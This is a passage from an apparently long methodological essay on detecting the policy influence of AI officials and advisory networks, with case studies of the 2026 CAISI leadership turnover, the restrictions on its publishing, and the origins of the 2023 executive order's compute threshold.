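Documents from the same agency also tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 40 documents come from ten agencies, with four documents each, and five of the agencies have a placement. If the correlation between documents from the same agency is 0.3, the smallest detectable effect becomes

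0.89 × √(1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.2 standard deviations.

Even this figure is too low, because 1.96 and 0.84 are large-sample values. With only ten agencies, it rises to about 1.4.

The extreme case is a study in which only one agency has a placement. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with one treated unit, 100 untreated units and no treatment effect. A common test that should wrongly report an effect 5 per cent of the time did so 84 per cent of the time. The test uses only the treated units to estimate how much they vary, so with one treated unit it estimates no variation. With five treated units, the error rate was still 15 per cent.

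A permutation test measures how unusual the treated agency's result is among all the agencies. The researcher recalculates the effect as if each agency in turn had received the placement. With one treated agency among ten, the most extreme result possible is ranking first out of ten, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1 and even a very large effect cannot be significant at the 5 per cent level. If two of the ten agencies had placements, there would be 45 possible pairs and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/45, or about 0.02.

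Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a permutation test to check whether leaders affect outcomes. They shuffled the order of each state's governors or each company's chief executives, without changing how long each leader served. They then checked whether the real order fitted the outcomes better than the shuffled orders did. They found that governors affected public finances and crime, but found little evidence that chief executives affected their companies' performance.

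The test shows only whether leaders matter as a group, and Berry and Fowler write that they cannot estimate any individual leader's effect with statistical confidence. It can also mislead if employers dismiss leaders after bad results. In a unit that has had two directors with equal terms, swapping them changes nothing, so the test gives no information.

### Tracing a single clause

Statistics cannot show whether one official changed one rule, but documents may. Process tracing tests rival accounts of a single decision against detailed evidence of how it came about. The most useful evidence is evidence that only one account predicts.

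In Anna's case, a researcher would collect every dated draft and record who proposed each clause, who objected and who approved it. If the 30-day period first appears in her edits, she may have thought of it, or a minister may have told her to write it. A memo in which she argues for 30 days against a minister who wants 10 is much stronger evidence, because she would have had little reason to write it if the minister had chosen the number.

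The strength of such evidence can be put in numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | Anna's idea) ÷ P(evidence | minister's idea).

Suppose the researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the 30 days were Anna's idea, and judges that a memo like this would turn up 30 per cent of the time if the idea was hers and 1 per cent of the time if it was the minister's. The memo is then 30 times as likely if the idea was Anna's, so the odds rise to 1/4 × 30 = 7.5 to 1, a probability of about 88 per cent. The inputs are judgements, but writing them down lets a critic see which one to dispute.

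Failing to find a memo would be weak evidence against Anna's influence, because officials settle many things by phone or in corridors and leave no record. On the same numbers, the search would find nothing 70 per cent of the time if the idea was hers and 99 per cent of the time if it was not, so finding nothing would lower the odds that it was hers only from 0.25 to about 0.18.

Process tracing can show that Anna put the number into the rule, but not what the runner-up for her job would have done. To estimate that, the researcher would need the shortlist and the runner-up's earlier writing on notice periods.

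### How far can interviews be trusted?

Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, but interviewees often have a stake in their answers. A think tank that wants its grant renewed may claim credit for a clause it merely supported. A minister will rarely admit that a junior fellow thought of a popular policy. An official with ties to effective altruism may play down any influence for fear of political attack.

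By the same calculation, a self-serving claim is weak evidence. If a fellow would claim credit 90 per cent of the time when it was deserved and 60 per cent of the time when it was not, the claim multiplies the odds of influence by only 1.5. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. Suppose a fellow who hopes for another grant would disclaim credit 40 per cent of the time when it was undeserved, but only 10 per cent of the time when it was deserved. A disclaimer then divides the odds of influence by four.

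Researchers get more reliable answers when they interview people separately, before showing them any documents, and ask about things that records can confirm. "Who first suggested 30 days, and at which meeting?" is a better question than "Were you influential?" Interviewing people who lost the argument also helps, because they have little reason to invent a victory for the other side. Agreement among people from the same network is weaker evidence than it seems, since they may have been repeating the same story to each other for years.

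### A feasible study

The most convincing study would decide by lottery which offices get a fellow. Suppose several fellowship programmes have 20 AI fellows to place and find 40 offices that want one. The researcher pairs similar offices, for example by party and committee, and tosses a coin for each pair. The winner can take a fellow this year, and the loser goes on a waiting list for next year. Because chance decides who goes first, offices' existing plans could explain a difference between the groups only by luck. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that when treatment is randomly assigned, a permutation test of whether it had any effect on anyone is exact, even in small samples.

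Before the lottery, the researcher would publish a short list of outcomes and how to measure them. One outcome could be the number of a network's published proposals that each office adopts, alongside the same count for a rival network's proposals. People who do not know which offices have fellows would do the counting.

With one outcome per office, the smallest effect that a study of 40 offices can detect is 0.89 standard deviations, the same as before. Also measuring each office in the year before the lottery lowers this threshold, because some differences between offices persist from year to year. If the two years' results have a correlation of 0.7, the threshold falls to about 0.63. Repeating the study with 40 new offices in each of the next two years lowers it further, to about 0.37.

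Some offices will not follow the lottery result. If 90 per cent of the winning offices take a fellow and 10 per cent of the waiting offices hire someone similar anyway, the gap between the groups is 80 per cent of the true effect, and the smallest detectable effect rises to about 0.46. The study should still compare the groups as the lottery created them, since offices that ignore the result may be unusual. The winning offices alone would need 60 fellows over three years. Horizon has had just over 100 fellows and alumni in total, so several programmes would have to take part.

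Drafts would be hard to obtain. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold internal discussions that come before a decision, and it does not cover Congress. British law has an exemption for the making of government policy. The researcher would therefore need each office to agree in advance to save dated drafts and record who made each edit. Some offices might agree if the researcher read the drafts in a secure room and took away only counts. However, staff who know that a researcher will read their drafts may settle their disagreements by phone instead.

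Governments generally have to award ordinary civil service jobs on merit, so a lottery could not fill them. A lottery would work better for fellowships with outside funding, and better in congressional offices than in AI units that handle classified material or companies' secrets. Results from a lottery that covers only Congress may not apply to a testing unit, where the work and the chain of command are very different.

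Fellows and host offices should give informed consent and be able to withdraw. Junior fellows need particular protection, because in a small office a published result could identify the one person it describes. The public cannot consent, although the policies affect them too. The best defence of the lottery is that the programmes have too few fellows for every office and must choose somehow. It would be harder to defend if it left an office without its only AI specialist during an emergency, so the rules should let such an office skip the waiting list. The researcher should record each exception and keep the office in its original group. The study's funder should not also fund the fellows.

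If some offices wait only one year for a fellow, the delay may be too short to show an effect on a rule that takes three years to write, but a longer delay would be harder on those offices. The lottery also could not separate the effect of a fellow's skill from the effect of their beliefs, because it compares offices that have a fellow with offices that don't. Separating the two would require some offices to accept a fellow assigned at random from either a network that favors strict regulation or one that favors light regulation, and few politicians are likely to agree to that.

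## What do the AI cases show so far?

Until someone runs such a lottery, evidence on AI has to come from cases that nobody designed as experiments. CAISI looks like the most promising case because it lost two directors within about three months in 2026 and its published work changed over the same period.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Accounts differ on whether Burns ever started work as director and on who decided against the appointment. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to a note under the story, an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI.

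In the Washington Post's account, Burns already had the job when the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic and forced a resignation. Hansen, who relayed this account in the trade publication MeriTalk, found that Burns's LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as an employer from December 2024. It is odd that the White House learned of public information so late, but the people who objected to Burns may not have been those who made the choice.

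Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job. That could fit Mitchell's version, since a new employee may well spend the first four days on onboarding. The accounts of who made the decision are harder to reconcile.

If Commerce simply preferred an experienced science administrator, the switch was an ordinary hiring decision. If the White House was acting against Anthropic, the company's legal fight with the administration is a confounder, because it could have affected how the government treated Anthropic's models no matter who ran the testing centre. That fight followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

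On any of these accounts, Burns was in charge for four days at most, so the case provides almost no evidence about what a researcher from an AI company would do as head of a testing unit.

### Seven months of instructions from above

Fall came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. On 5 May, less than two weeks after the change of director, the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

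A few days later the announcement disappeared from the centre's website. A source told Axios that staff had received no explanation for the instruction to remove it (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Sources told CNN that the White House thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order President Trump was about to sign (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The head of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Senator Budd's office cites the article in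 its letter of 26 June, which asks the White House to let the centre keep publishing.

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's sources described a pause in public reports while the administration put the order into effect. The sources expected the centre to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. Gold adds that the centre had to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

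Fall resigned on 20 July, and explanations for this departure also differ. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna cites reports that the White House ousted both Fall and Burns, and asks Lutnick to explain both departures. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. Commerce said it expected to name a new director within weeks, but the centre still had only an acting director in November. That month, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

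### Was the change of director a natural experiment?

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to policy determines who holds a post. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, for example, studied countries whose leaders died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with economic policy. The switch from Burns to Fall was not a natural experiment, because the people who chose to make it also controlled the centre's policy.

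Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre about six months before October, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed. That puts the invitation around mid-April, within weeks of the change of director. An event study centred on late April would therefore measure the combined effect of a new director and two new overseers. Anthropic also announced Mythos that month, which gave all of them a new reason to care about testing.

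The events of May are more informative than a comparison of directors. Fall was director both when the centre announced the three agreements and when it deleted the announcement, so a change of director cannot explain the reversal. An instruction from the White House can explain it. Fall probably deserves little credit for the agreements either, because companies are unlikely to have negotiated access to unreleased models from scratch in under two weeks.

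Paul Christiano is a similar test case at a less senior level. He is a former OpenAI researcher who joined the centre under President Biden, and critics of advisory networks worry about the influence of specialists like him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still lists him as the centre's head of AI safety after the June instruction to stop publishing, so its most prominent safety specialist was in place when the White House restricted its reports. He may still have influenced which tests the centre ran, but he did not have enough influence to keep the results public.

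Transformer also reports that the centre's technical work had little influence on the year's biggest decision about a model. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. Fall's office appears to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Yet the decision resulted from a struggle between people close to the president, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the publication belongs to a network that wants a stronger testing centre, and its article argues for one. The writer therefore had some reason to exaggerate how far officials ignored the centre's existing work, because that neglect is part of the argument for reform.

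### Counting what the centre published

The halt in publishing was less complete than the headlines suggested. On 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's article, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later, covering a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

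The table counts the model evaluations that are known from these months.

| Period in 2026 | Director | Evaluations published | Instruction from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April to 8 June | Fall | 1 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Delete the announcement of new agreements |
| 9 June to 20 July | Fall | 1 (GLM-5.2) | Pause public reports |
| 21 July to 8 November | Raman, acting | 1 (Kimi K3, with the UK institute) | Move senior officials to the White House |

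CAISI released an evaluation of a DeepSeek model on 30 September 2025. In the next 252 days, up to the Journal's article, it is known to have released two more, an average of one every 126 days. These covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November. Two more evaluations then appeared within 44 days. Someone who looked only at June and July could therefore conclude that CAISI published more often after the instruction to stop.

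The later silence is no easier to interpret. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, 108 days after the Kimi K3 evaluation. If evaluations came out at random at the earlier rate, the chance of seeing none in 108 days would be

e^(−108/126) ≈ 42%.

A gap of that length would therefore not be unusual even without interference. If the centre published other evaluations before June, the earlier rate was higher than the counts show and the gap is more surprising. The evidence of interference comes from what officials told reporters, and the counts add very little to it.

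The content of the reports may have changed more than their number. Under the AI Action Plan, which Dean Ball mainly drafted, the centre was to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna cites reports that the centre's latest evaluations left out such findings. If so, a policy that someone from an advisory network had helped write lapsed after the drafter left. Nobody had to amend the plan, because "as appropriate" left the choice to whoever was in charge later.

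The centre has also continued to publish guidance. News from NIST, its parent institute, includes a draft on how to test whether AI gives people dangerous new abilities, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. Counting guidance and test results separately would help a researcher notice both the loss of test results and any shift towards writing methods for others to use. The unpublished tests are the most important missing data. Without them, nobody outside government can tell whether Fall or Raman changed what the centre tested, or only what it was allowed to release.

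### The UK institute as a comparison

The UK AI Security Institute faced the same new models as CAISI but was not under the White House. In the summer of 2026 it published its own cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the models that CAISI evaluated. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for their newest models listed several weaknesses discovered by the British testers and none discovered by CAISI. Something particular to the United States therefore probably made CAISI go quiet, since alarm about powerful models did not by itself have that effect on the British institute.

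Subtracting the British change from the American one would narrow the explanation but not isolate the new director's effect. The co-managers, the June order and the dispute with Anthropic are also American and also date from the first half of 2026, so the difference would include their effects too.

The British institute is also an imperfect guide to what CAISI would have done without its change in leadership. The institute changed leaders too, when a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. One of its leaders, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute a route to the head of government that CAISI lacked until the White House took a closer interest. The two units also worked together on Kimi K3. If CAISI could publish those results only because it had a foreign partner, the British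 institute changed the outcome a researcher would be measuring.

CAISI also has a much smaller budget than the British institute. The Associated Press puts it at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. These ratios are more consistent than they look, because the first uses only CAISI's annual $10 million appropriation and the second adds $5 million a year from a two-year government loan.

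A useful comparison would need both units to disclose how many staff hours they spent on each risk before and after April, perhaps to a researcher under security rules. The researcher could then use the British hours to estimate how much of any American change was a response to new models. But with only one treated unit and one comparison unit, no statistical test could separate the effect from ordinary differences between the two institutions.

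### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI is a better subject for process tracing because it contains an unusually specific clause. The order, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with its safety test results. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

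In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government, had played a key role in drafting the order and had promoted the reporting requirements, among other provisions. Politico relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior researcher, Jeff Alstott, had worked in the Biden White House before moving to RAND in 2022.

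By 2023 Matheny and Alstott had left government and were advising their former colleagues from outside, so the relevant career move was an exit, not a placement. But the White House also employed people who had entered government from the same circles. Ben Buchanan, its special adviser on AI, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy's funding had helped to establish. The clause could have come from RAND, from those officials or from neither.

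Public documents show that RAND had the idea early. In testimony to the Senate in the first half of 2023, Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs, with 10²⁷ "bit operations" as an example of a large run. A bit operation counts an ordinary operation once for every bit in the numbers it uses. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, Matheny's example corresponds to

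10²⁷ ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations,

a little below the threshold in the order. The testimony and the order therefore share a legal basis, two kinds of thing to report and nearly the same scale. Few people would have arrived at that combination by chance.

However, the number could have come from elsewhere. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Matheny's testimony was also public, so White House staff could have borrowed from it without private help from RAND. Suppose a match this close was 80 per cent likely if RAND supplied the clause and 40 per cent likely if White House staff wrote it after reading widely. The match would then only double the odds that RAND supplied it.

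The recording is stronger evidence than a boast in a funding application, since the speakers did not expect the public to hear it. But people also exaggerate their influence to colleagues. The researcher Politico quoted was anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge what that person could have seen.

Dated drafts, comments from other departments and messages between RAND and the White House could settle the matter. An executive order has no docket, and no public proposal preceded this one. Under the Presidential Records Act, people can begin to request Biden's White House records in January 2030, and some confidential advice may stay closed until January 2037. In the meantime, RAND could release what it sent, and a researcher could ask the officials who drafted the order when the figure of 10²⁶ first appeared and in whose draft.

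Even proof that Alstott drafted the clause would not establish capture. Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences is not enough to show capture. The evidence from the clause itself is mixed. Matheny was then a trustee of a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, which is a reason to check whether the threshold favoured Anthropic. But the same threshold applied to every developer, so Anthropic got no exemption that OpenAI or Google lacked. It also did not burden small competitors, who could not afford training runs of that size. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the largest known model of the day was exempt too. The duty fell on companies planning larger models, which looks more like a belief about where the danger would come from than a favour to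 one company.

### What survived the revocation

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies and kept the threshold of 10²⁶. The bureau had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Counting only binding federal rules, whoever wrote the clause achieved a reporting duty that lasted about a year.

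The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was still used after the revocation. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, uses it to define the models the law covers. The state's legislators had already used it in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A study that ended with the revocation, or looked only at the federal government, would miss this. But the state law is not clear evidence of RAND's influence either. By then 10²⁶ was the best-known number in American AI policy, and a legislator might have copied it simply because companies were already used to it.

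The chief AI officers and the testing institute that became CAISI also survived, though the new administration changed what it wanted from them.

### What 17 experts believed about industry influence

Companies may have influenced AI policy without anyone changing jobs. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about which outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how industry tries to bring them about. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others.

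| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The movement of staff between companies and government is not among these six most common answers, which is a reason not to assume that the revolving door is industry's main route into policy. It doesn't show that the revolving door has little effect, because the interviews recorded how many experts mentioned each channel, and experts may mention a channel because it is familiar rather than because it is powerful. Almost everyone in AI policy has watched a chief executive tell Congress what to worry about, but very few have watched a former company employee edit a definition in an unpublished draft.

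The interviews also could not establish what policy would have been without the companies. A president who dislikes regulation could weaken it without being lobbied, though an expert who sees weak regulation follow heavy lobbying may reasonably connect the two. The 17 interviewees were chosen for their expertise, so the difference between 10 mentions and 7 could also reflect who agreed to talk.

Nine of the experts pointed to companies' control of information as a channel. Tran and colleagues have since partly checked this, and found that business comments on AI dockets contained less evidence than comments from universities or civil society organisations. Both findings can be right if companies save their best information for private meetings, but the comments do show that the experts' impressions cannot replace measurements.

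Neither piece of research links an AI official's career to a policy outcome. The Brookings study of chief AI officers doesn't either, because it tracks where people went, not what they decided. The dockets that Tran and colleagues collected would be a reasonable place to start, since Federal Register notices usually name an official to contact, whose career a researcher could look up. But that official may have had little to do with the drafting, and with only 40 dockets from ten agencies, such a study could reliably detect only very large effects.
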